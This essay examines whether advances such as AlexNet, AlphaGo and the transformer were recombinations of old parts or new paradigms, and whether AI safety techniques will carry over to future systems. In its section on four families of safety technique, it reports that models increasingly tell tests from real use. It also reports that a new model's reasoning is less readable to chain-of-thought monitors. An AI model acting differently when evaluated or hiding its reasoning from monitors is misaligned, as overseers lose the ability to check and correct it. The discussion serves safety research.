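# Were the major advances in machine learning recombinations or new paradigms, and will safety techniques carry over?

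## What a learning system is made of, and why its history matters for safety

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which improve at a task through examples or trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. It produced today's chatbots and image generators. The field has made a series of large advances since 2012. Some people describe these advances as recombinations of old parts, while others say at least some were new paradigms, meaning breaks with earlier methods that changed how researchers worked. The disagreement matters to researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because they have developed their techniques on existing systems and want to know whether those techniques will work on future ones.

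### The components

The *Introduction* to *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, shows why machine learning is useful with the example of a wake-word detector, the small program in a phone or speaker that detects when someone says "Alexa". A microphone delivers roughly 44,000 numbers a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably turns those numbers into a yes or no. But people recognise the word easily, so engineers can create the first component of a learning system, the data, by collecting many short recordings and marking each one yes or no by ear.

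The second part is the model, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The textbook compares them to knobs. One setting makes the program respond to the word "Alexa", and another would make it respond to "Apricot". In a neural network, the knobs are the strengths of the connections between simple units. These units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and connections, called the architecture, and training then sets the weights.

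Training needs a definition of success, and the objective supplies it: a formula that scores how badly the model is doing, so that lower is better. Suppose the detector outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1 for each recording, and the label $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Averaging the squared error over $N$ recordings gives the loss

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(p_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

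where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $x_i$ for the $i$-th recording. Counting wrong answers would be the more obvious score. But a tiny turn of one knob usually leaves that count exactly where it was, which gives the training procedure nothing to go on, so engineers train on a smooth substitute. Even in this toy case, then, the quantity in the formula stands in for the one people care about.

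The optimizer is the procedure that turns the knobs. Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks, relies on versions of gradient descent. For each weight the procedure works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

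The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If raising one weight by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the procedure lowers that weight by 0.02. It adjusts all the other weights in the same way, then recomputes the slopes and repeats, often many thousands of times. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this practical by computing all the slopes in one pass from the output layer back towards the input.

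Computing power, the fifth component, determines how large the network can be and how long it can train. It is easy to overlook because it isn't an idea. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history from the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) recounts that researchers showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train multilayer networks, but that such networks then failed for years to beat rival methods consistently. In Hsu's account, they needed the mass of data that the web made available and cheap parallel arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), both of which came from outside AI. Engineers had first built GPUs for computer games.

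The last component is the computation a trained system spends on each input. A trained detector can run once on each recording, or it can run on five slightly shifted copies and take a majority vote, which takes five times as much computation and may well be more accurate. The weights are the same either way. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats this budget (the number of samples, the number of reasoning steps, the depth of a search) as a separate way to improve a system, alongside making the model bigger. For language models, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending a single line of reasoning, sampling many complete answers and voting on them or checking them, and searching over partial answers. The simplest versions go back at least to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, which averaged its predictions over ten crops of every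 photograph.

A learning system can also be divided into fewer than six parts. *Components of Machine Learning* (Jung, 2019) uses three: data, the set of functions the model can represent, and the loss. It describes machine learning methods in general as combinations of choices for these three parts. If every method is a combination, calling an advance a combination tells us nothing until someone checks whether the choices themselves were old. Research papers often make this check possible by listing their components. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presents the transformer architecture as its new part. The other components it lists are a standard collection of about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, an existing optimizer called Adam, and eight GPUs, which took three and a half days to train the larger model.

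### The kinds of learning

The wake-word detector uses supervised learning. Each training example is labeled with the right answer, and the model must predict the answer for new examples. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, supervised learning accounts for most successful industrial uses of machine learning. Its drawback is that someone has to label the training examples.

Learning by predicting data, or self-supervised learning, avoids this problem. The developers hide part of the data and train the model to predict the hidden part from the rest. When the hidden part is a word in a sentence, that word serves as the label, so ordinary text becomes training material without anyone having to label it. Language models learn this way during pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, usually by predicting what comes next in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*,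 an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but is not yet a good assistant.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards rather than by copying right answers. It acts in an environment, and training adjusts its policy (the function from what it observes to what it does) to collect more reward. A chess program might receive its only reward at the end of the game, 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the training procedure has to work out which of forty moves deserve the credit. Developers apply the same method to language models after pretraining. The actions are pieces of text, and the reward comes from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

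These kinds of learning overlap. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that any supervised problem can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning problem, with one action for each possible label and a reward based on the original loss function. Switching from one kind of learning to another may therefore be a smaller change than it sounds.

### The landmark systems

- **2012:** AlexNet, the work of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes with considerably fewer errors than earlier programs.
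- **2015:** DeepMind's deep Q-network learns to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen.
- **2016:** AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- **2017:** Researchers at Google publish the transformer, an architecture for machine translation that later becomes the basis of large language models.
- **2018:** BERT, a Google transformer, learns from unlabelled text by filling in missing words.
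- **2020:** OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger language model, handles many tasks without separate training for each.
- **2020:** Diffusion models, an idea from 2015, begin to produce convincing images by removing noise step by step.
- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that owes its manners to reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- **2024:** OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, writes out long working before it answers.
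- **2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download.

Improvements used to come largely from bigger models with more data and computing power in initial training. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation when the model is used.

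Any list of major advances reflects its compiler's purpose. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, names six landmarks in the development of modern language models, starting with the neural networks of the 1950s. It leaves out AlphaGo and diffusion models, which were not part of that development. Dates don't settle how new an advance was either, and sources describing much the same events judge this differently. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that researchers in effect "rediscovered" several mainstays of the field after a long dormancy, including a type of image-recognition network from the 1990s, but it also says that recent progress is more than new hardware applied to decades-old algorithms. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on novelty and treats the arrival of large pretrained systems such as GPT-3 as a change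 of paradigm.

### Four families of safety technique

Most techniques developers use to make such systems safer, or to find out whether they are safe, fall into four families. The families differ in how much they assume about the system, which largely determines how a design change could affect them.

Training on feedback uses judgements of a model's outputs to change its weights. The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In some variants, another AI model does part of the judging. The technique requires outputs that somebody can judge and weights that training can adjust, but it doesn't require anyone to understand what the weights mean.

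Behavioural testing means giving a system tasks and recording what it does, such as whether it helps with a request for a weapon or cheats on a programming problem. Because the tester needs only inputs and outputs, the method can in principle be used on any architecture, but its results can be falsely reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from before a system's release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks afterwards. The report adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

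Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a network computes by examining its internals. In an early and modest example, Vaswani and colleagues examined their transformer's attention heads, the parts that determine which words in a sentence bear on which others, and found that many appeared to track the sentence's grammar. This analysis has no direct counterpart in a network without attention heads, so interpretability looks like the family of safety techniques least likely to carry over to a new architecture. It is also far from finished on the current one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls the inner workings of models poorly understood.

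Reading the chain of thought is the newest of the four. Reasoning models produce written working before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of trouble. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions the method depends on: the working must exist and be necessary for hard problems; it must be in readable language; it must match the computation that produced the answer; the monitor must catch harmful behaviour when it shows; and reading the working must reveal more than watching the system's actions would. The third condition already looks doubtful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined working on grade-school mathematics, where the models had no monitor to evade, and found that correct answers often came with invalid steps, especially on harder problems.

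The first condition is also becoming less secure. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models, as quoted by Davies and Bearman, and said that Astra could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Press reports suggest that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly and so does more reasoning before it writes a word. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, a fairly small rearrangement of a familiar architecture may have weakened a safety technique, so we shouldn't assume that safety techniques will carry over easily to new systems just because they are built from old parts.

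### What depends on the answer

Safety researchers have to decide now what to work on, and they can only experiment on systems they have. If the next powerful systems are rearrangements of known parts, much of today's work may apply to them after some ordinary engineering, and it makes sense to keep refining it. If those systems break with earlier ones, the work may not apply, and researchers could have to start again with little time. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope expects future advances to leave existing techniques largely usable, as past ones did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk writer Pope was answering, expects the techniques to fail as AI systems become more capable.

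## What counts as a recombination and what counts as a new paradigm

The record of past advances can't support either side until "recombination" and "new paradigm" have definite meanings. Economists use "recombination" to describe where the parts of an invention came from, and historians of science use "new paradigm" to describe how a community of researchers works. These are separate matters, so an advance can be both.

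### Recombination

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as rearrangements of old ones. He compared research to an agricultural station crossing existing plant varieties to breed better ones. He also cited Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials with the rest of the light bulb before finding one that worked as a filament.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a post on the innovation blog New Things Under the Sun, works through the arithmetic of such a model. A stock of $n$ ideas contains

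$$\binom{n}{2}=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950. Suppose that 1% of pairs turn out to be useful. Researchers who test them all gain 49 new ideas, and each of these becomes a part that they can combine with others. The stock of 149 now gives 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and those yield about 61 more. By the sixth round there are 153 million pairs to consider. If each test costs a million dollars, the entire output of the US economy in 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests a year. The supply of combinations soon stops mattering, and progress depends on how fast people can find the good ones. That was Weitzman's main conclusion.

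Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, drops the restriction to pairs. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $N$ ingredients, there are $2^N$ recipes, so 266 ingredients give more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of these recipes are worthless, and Jones treats the quality of each as an independent random draw, so after $K$ recipes the next one has about a $1/K$ chance of beating the best so far. If outstanding recipes are also very rare, as they are under a normal distribution, steady exponential progress requires the number of recipes considered to grow like $2^N$, with $N$ itself growing exponentially. Nobody can build that many things, so the model works only if researchers can dismiss most combinations without trying them.

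"Recombination" describes only where an advance's parts came from. An advance made entirely of old parts may therefore have been very hard to find, and it may be very large.

Brian Arthur, an economist who studies complex systems, reached a similar view from case histories in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that every technology is a combination of parts, and that each part is itself a smaller technology with parts of its own. But he also recognized another kind of novelty, in which inventors base a device on a principle that nobody had used for that purpose. For example, the jet engine uses compressors and turbines, which already existed, but it drives an aircraft in a different way from a piston engine with a propeller.

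Recombination is also the normal case. Jones cites a study of US patents by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that half the patents of the 1800s combined known technologies in a new way, and that over three quarters of recent ones do. More than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) attributes a sharp rise in the novelty of American inventions to industrial research labs, which brought skilled specialists together in teams. If most inventions in most fields are recombinations, we learn little about machine learning in particular from finding that AlexNet or the transformer was one, and we don't learn what happens to the expertise people built up around the previous design.

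### Changing a part and changing the links

That was the question of Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, a study of why established companies sometimes fail when a product changes only slightly. A product consists of components, each of which embodies a core design concept (an electric motor, say, as the way to turn a fan). It also has an architecture, by which Henderson and Clark mean the way the components fit and work together. This is broader than the architecture of a neural network, which is only one component of a learning system. An innovation can change the core concepts, the links between components, both, or neither:

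| | Links unchanged | Links changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Core concepts kept** | Incremental: a ceiling fan gets a better blade | Architectural: a portable fan replaces the ceiling fan |
| **Core concepts overturned** | Modular: a digital telephone dial replaces an analogue one | Radical: central air conditioning replaces the fan |

The portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system, like the ceiling fan. But its motor sits in the room instead of out of sight above it, and the sizes of the motor and blade and the weight of the housing affect one another in new ways, so a company that knows blades and motors well may still design a bad portable fan.

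In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio. RCA was skilled in every technology involved, but saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony, then small and fairly new, entered the American market with a portable transistor radio. For many years Sony made its radios with technology licensed from RCA, yet RCA struggled to match them. Xerox had a similar experience in the 1970s, when competitors brought out small copiers. Xerox had invented the core technologies, but it took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time.

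Henderson and Clark explain such failures by the way organisations learn. While a technology is young, engineers try many arrangements. Early cars had petrol, electric or steam engines, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once one arrangement wins, engineers stop reconsidering it and work on improving the parts. Their knowledge of how the parts fit together settles into routines that determine which teams talk to each other, which information they ignore and which solutions they try first. Because they no longer think about this knowledge, they don't notice when it goes out of date. A radical innovation makes it obvious that the company must learn something new. An architectural one leaves much of the company's expertise useful but turns the rest into a handicap, and the company has to work out which is which.

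A safety technique can depend on a part of a model or on a link between parts. A tool for examining attention heads works only on models that have them. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on a link, because it works only if the computation that produces the answer runs through the written reasoning. If GPT-6 Astra is the looped transformer that press reports describe, its parts are familiar, but it changes the link that this monitoring relies on.

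Henderson and Clark studied manufacturers, whose troubles came partly from market share and internal politics. Safety researchers have no product line to defend, but they have spent years learning one arrangement of parts, and that kind of expertise made the change hard for RCA and Xerox to see.

### Kuhn's paradigms

Thomas Kuhn gave "paradigm" its modern meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used it for the model solutions, methods and standards of success that a research community shares. Exemplars, the solved problems that researchers copy, are central to a paradigm. For example, physics students learn what Newton's laws mean by working through problems about pendulums and inclined planes until they can treat a new problem as another case of one they know.

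Most research is what Kuhn called normal science. Researchers apply the exemplars to more problems and make the results more precise, without questioning the framework. Some results don't fit it. If enough of these anomalies build up, the field enters a crisis, in which researchers lose confidence in the framework and start to consider rivals. A revolution follows if the community adopts one of the rivals.

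Kuhn's most disputed claim was that successive paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral standard for comparing them. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) distinguishes three aspects of this. Key terms change their meaning, as "mass" did between Newton and Einstein. Researchers in different paradigms observe different things, because observation depends partly on theory. They also disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving one.

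Kuhn himself used "paradigm" loosely. The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted at least 21 senses of the word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and Kuhn later separated the narrow meaning (an exemplar) from the broad one (everything the community shares). People in AI use the word even more loosely. For example, they call improving language models by enlarging the models, their data and their computing budgets "the scaling paradigm". In Kuhn's terms this is close to normal science, since it extends an accepted solution by known means.

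Dhar follows Kuhn more closely by naming an exemplar for each of four paradigms in AI: expert systems built from hand-written rules, machine learning, deep learning, and "general intelligence" built on pretrained models. But Dhar's paradigms are cumulative, so they need not be incommensurable. Each keeps the previous one's sources of knowledge and adds to them, and each begins when researchers get past a bottleneck that held up the one before. Dhar also counts pretrained models as a new paradigm largely because one system can now do many tasks, a change in capability that may or may not come with a change in how researchers work.

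### When the standard of success changes

Dotan and Milli ask how much of Kuhn's account applies to machine learning, where researchers mostly build things and propose few theories. They argue that "model-types", such as neural networks, decision trees or support vector machines (a method that separates classes of data by the widest possible margin), play much of the role of a paradigm. Researchers commit to one because of a striking success that they expect to generalise. The commitment determines which problems they choose, where they look for solutions and what equipment they build. Once deep learning was popular, for example, companies wrote software and designed chips for it, which made it even easier to use.

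Dotan and Milli drop the claims about meaning and observation, since a neural network isn't a theory of the world, and keep the one about standards. Suppose model A predicts better when both models learn from a thousand examples, and model B predicts better when both learn from a million. Which model is better depends on the number of examples, and people committed to A and B will disagree about how many is reasonable. Deep learning was like model B, and Dotan and Milli argue that its rise came together with a habit of judging models where data and computing power were plentiful. Researchers could have given more weight to learning from little data, using little energy, or producing models that people can inspect, and on those measures the older methods often did better.

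They may overstate the case a little. The contest that made deep learning famous had run since 2010 and received no deep learning entries in its first two years, so its rules were not written to suit neural networks. People using other methods had already agreed to compete on accuracy with more than a million images. Afterwards, the field changed how much weight it gave that contest compared with everything else a model might be good at. The point still matters for safety, because a field that starts judging systems by a new standard may stop measuring a property that safety researchers need, even if nobody decides to give it up.

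### The triviality objection

Any advance can look like a recombination or a new paradigm, depending on how finely we describe it. A transformer consists of multiplication, addition and exponentials, which are all centuries old, but described more coarsely it is a machine that nobody had built before, as is every other system. Jung's definition of machine learning methods as combinations of data, model and loss raises the same problem. The distinction is useful only if some ideas could fall outside recombination, as the economist Songyuan Teng assumes in asking whether recombination crowds out fundamentally novel ideas.

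We should choose one level of description in advance and keep to it. The natural level here is the component: an architecture, a training objective, an optimizer, a search procedure or a kind of data. Researchers name, publish and reuse these separately. A component counts as old if someone had already used it in a working system, even if few people noticed. Under this rule, the claim that a system was a recombination can be false, for example if the system depended on a training objective that no earlier working system had used.

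Comparing advances by their components is a choice, and a finer level of description would make more of them look like recombinations. But safety techniques also depend on features at roughly the level of components. Feedback training needs weights that an optimizer can adjust, and interpretability tools are usually built for a particular architecture. A description so fine that every advance is just arithmetic wouldn't help anyone judge whether a technique will carry over.

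With the level fixed, we can put four tests to any landmark system:

- How old were its parts? This asks for the date when each component first worked somewhere.
- What exactly was new? The answer could be a component, a link between components, or only the scale.
- Did research practice change? Signs of this are new exemplars, new standards of success, and researchers who abandon earlier methods.
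- Did earlier tools still work? These include the methods that people used to test, inspect and correct the previous systems.

The age of a system's parts doesn't settle whether existing tools will work on it. The optimizer Adam was a new component in 2014, but researchers who switched to it could go on testing and inspecting networks exactly as before. RCA already understood everything in the transistor radio, yet its expertise failed. Scott Alexander's family tree of AI systems traces where the parts of today's models came from, so it can show how old those parts are without showing whether existing tools still work.

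For safety, what matters most is whether earlier tools still work. Learning that a new system's parts date from the 1980s doesn't directly help a developer judge whether a monitoring technique will catch its bad behaviour. The age of the parts, the nature of the novelty and the change in practice are useful only as evidence about whether the tools will work, and the strength of that evidence has to be judged from cases. The answer can also differ between tools, since a single change may leave behavioural testing working but ruin interpretability.

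### The tests on AlexNet

AlexNet is a good first case because almost everyone agrees that it changed the field and its parts are easy to date. The oldest part is backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method for computing slopes in 1970, and in 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it well known as a way to train multilayer networks. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole image instead of learning separate ones for every position. Kunihiko Fukushima described a network of this kind in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun's group used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten postcodes.

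The graphics chips were newer. Nvidia sold the first chip it called a GPU in 1999, and from 2007 its CUDA software made GPUs much easier to use for general arithmetic. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two GPUs for five or six days.

The network used rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, leaving positive inputs unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. More common units squeezed every input into a narrow range, and their slope almost vanished for large inputs, which made training by gradient descent slow. Fukushima had used ReLUs in 1969, and Nair and Hinton revived them in 2010. When Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit on a smaller network, the version with ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster.

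Dropout is hard to classify. It switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. Hinton and four co-workers, including Krizhevsky and Sutskever, described it in July 2012, less than three months before the contest result. By the letter of the rule it was an old component, but in any ordinary sense the people who built AlexNet had just invented it. One can also describe dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation, and averaging was old, but that would change the level of description halfway through.

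AlexNet's combination of convolutional networks and GPUs was less new than its fame suggests. Dotan and Milli note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Those networks were also convolutional and ran on GPUs. AlexNet added dropout, ReLUs and, above all, size. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs, whereas PASCAL VOC, the better-established image contest, had offered 19,737 images in 20 classes in 2010. When the ImageNet collection appeared in 2009, sceptics had asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before they could recognise one.

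In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program made five guesses for each photograph and scored an error if none was right. AlexNet, built by Krizhevsky and colleagues, had an error rate of 16.4%, or 15.3% in a version that also used extra training images. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 26.2%, and the best result of the previous year was 25.8%. The 16.4% came from averaging five networks, but a single network had an error rate of about 18%, so averaging explains only a small part of AlexNet's lead over the runner-up.

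Research practice changed quickly after AlexNet appeared in 2012. Until then, most image recognition specialists designed features by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each patch of a picture, and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. AlexNet learned its features from the pixels. By 2014 nearly all ImageNet entries used deep learning, and the winning entry's error rate had fallen to 6.7%. Standards also changed, as leading results came to use much more computing power. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI analysis in which that computing power doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterward.

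Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, measured how the value of researchers' expertise changed. They followed 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, and compared each year's papers with the same person's earlier ones. After 2013, when a researcher's papers were 10 points closer to their earlier work on a 100-point scale, the papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations, though the researcher published about 0.28 more of them a year. This citation gap was near zero until 2015 and then grew, so old expertise seems to have lost value gradually, over a decade. The declining popularity of older topics accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. The effect is modest, and when the researchers were compared in matched pairs of more and less persistent people, the difference in citations could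 have been chance.

The shift to deep learning met Kuhn's criteria for a paradigm shift, except that no crisis preceded it. AlexNet was an exemplar, normal science followed from it, and the standards of success changed. Bao and colleagues write that the shift was largely unexpected among mainstream researchers, who thought deep networks were impractical and had too little theory behind them, and who were making slow but respectable progress without them.

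Only some of the earlier tools carried over to deep networks. Measuring errors on photographs the system hadn't seen worked as before, and established that AlexNet had won. But in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed a weakness this test had missed, which was that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make AlexNet and similar networks misclassify it. Engineers could look up how much weight a simple classifier gave each hand-designed feature, but they had no comparable way to interpret AlexNet's 60 million weights, spread over eight layers. Deep networks also lack the mathematical guarantee that training a support vector machine will find the best solution to the problem as posed. Few people in 2012 used any of these tools to keep an AI system from doing harm, so we can learn only a limited amount about safety techniques from this case.

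Researchers soon built replacements. In November 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a method to show which patterns in an image activate a given part of a convolutional network. They used it to find flaws in AlexNet's first two layers, and their corrected version made fewer errors.

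## AlphaGo: search, neural networks and self-play

Three years after AlexNet, DeepMind put convolutional networks of the same general kind inside AlphaGo, a Go program that looked ahead through possible moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the design after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, a result that many people had thought was at least a decade away.

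A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. The figures for Go are about 250 and 150. That gives very roughly $35^{80}\approx10^{123}$ possible games of chess and $250^{150}\approx10^{360}$ of Go. No program can examine them all, but it can consider only a few moves in each position, and stop looking ahead at some point to estimate who is winning. Chess programs made that estimate with a scoring formula that people wrote by hand, but nobody had found a good one for Go.

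### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's training had three stages. In the first, a 13-layer policy network learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an internet server. In games it hadn't seen, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group.

In the second stage, a copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was $z=1$ for a win and $z=-1$ for a loss, and after each batch of games the training procedure changed the weights $\rho$ in the direction

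$$\Delta\rho\;\propto\;\frac{\partial\log p_\rho(a\mid s)}{\partial\rho}\,z$$

where $p_\rho(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to move $a$ in position $s$. Every move in a won game becomes slightly more likely, and every move in a lost game slightly less. This is crude, since winners also make bad moves, but the errors tend to average out over 1.28 million games. After a day of this on 50 GPUs, the new network beat the old one in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead at all.

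The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and predicts the final result as a number between −1 and 1. DeepMind first trained it on human games, but it memorised their results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. This brought the error to 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

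AlphaGo combines these pieces using Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches the edge of what the program has explored. There AlphaGo averages the value network's prediction with the result of a rollout, a quick game played to the end by a much simpler policy. This simpler policy needs 2 microseconds per move, while the policy network needs 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo then adds the averaged estimate to the record of every move on the path.

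At each step down the tree, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, and $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum runs over all moves available in that position. The constant $c$, which AlphaGo sets to 5, determines how much the search explores.

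Suppose there are only two moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. After 100 simulations, 81 have tried A, with an average result of 0.1, and 19 have tried B, with an average of 0.2. The scores are

$$\text{A: }\;0.1+5\times0.8\times\tfrac{10}{82}\approx0.59\qquad\qquad\text{B: }\;0.2+5\times0.2\times\tfrac{10}{20}=0.70$$

so the next simulation tries B. If the two averages stayed where they are, B would have had about 6,500 of the first 10,000 simulations. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so it would play B, which the network had rated four times less likely than A. The network decides where the search looks first, and the results of the search can overrule it.

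The search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger one from the second stage. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players consider a wide range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one. The finished program therefore did not use the self-play network to choose moves. That network instead generated the games used to train the value network.

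### Where the parts came from

Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search for Go in 2006, and within a year he was using patterns learned from expert games to narrow the search. AlphaGo's rule for choosing moves during its search is a variant of one that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. The second stage of AlphaGo's training uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

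Self-play is older still. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s learned partly by playing itself. The best-known predecessor is TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM from about 1992. Its neural network learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself, and the program reached the level of the best human players. Others tried similar methods on Go in the 1990s, sometimes with convolutional networks, but their programs played at the level of weak amateurs.

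In 2008, Vinod Nair and Sutskever, who later helped build AlexNet, trained convolutional networks to imitate Go experts. Two groups did this with much larger networks in 2014 and 2015. One group included Huang, Silver and Sutskever, who all later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. Its network predicted about 55% of expert moves and, without search, won 11% of its games against the Go program Pachi. The group also tried to combine the network with tree search, but the network was too slow for them to make much progress.

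AlphaGo's engineers solved that problem by running the search on ordinary processors while GPUs evaluated positions in the background. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* judged in 2016 that the algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs". That seems fair as a description of the individual components, but it undersells the value network a little, because no earlier network for evaluating Go positions had been good enough to matter in a strong program.

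### What each part contributed

AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on many machines, with 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. They also played five informal games with shorter time limits, of which Fan Hui won two. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

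Silver and colleagues also rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. They used the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete single-machine program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| *Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program* | *1,929* |
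| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |

The versions without the policy network used a simpler policy based on small patterns of stones. Any two of the three parts made a program stronger than Crazy Stone, but no single part did. The complete program was more than 1,200 points stronger than the best version with only one part, so most of AlphaGo's lead came from the combination. The program was also about 700 points weaker when it ran on one GPU instead of eight.

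### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which described AlphaGo Zero, a simpler and much stronger version of AlphaGo. They removed human games from training, so the program started from random play. They also removed the hand-designed descriptions of the board, leaving only the positions of the stones over the last few moves and whose turn it was. They dropped rollouts and merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs.

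They also changed the learning method. The original AlphaGo searched only when it played, after training had finished. AlphaGo Zero searches during training as well, with 1,600 simulations for every move of its games against itself, and the network learns to imitate the result. In the example above, the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the search divided its visits about 35 to 65. Those proportions become the network's new target. For each position, the loss is

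$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term compares the predicted result $v$ with the actual winner $z$, and the second compares the network's move probabilities $p$ with the search's proportions $\pi$. A better network then guides the next search, which finds better moves for the network to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, the same network scored only 3,055.

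To measure the new architecture's contribution, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same collection of games. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Researchers at Microsoft had introduced residual networks for image recognition in 2015.

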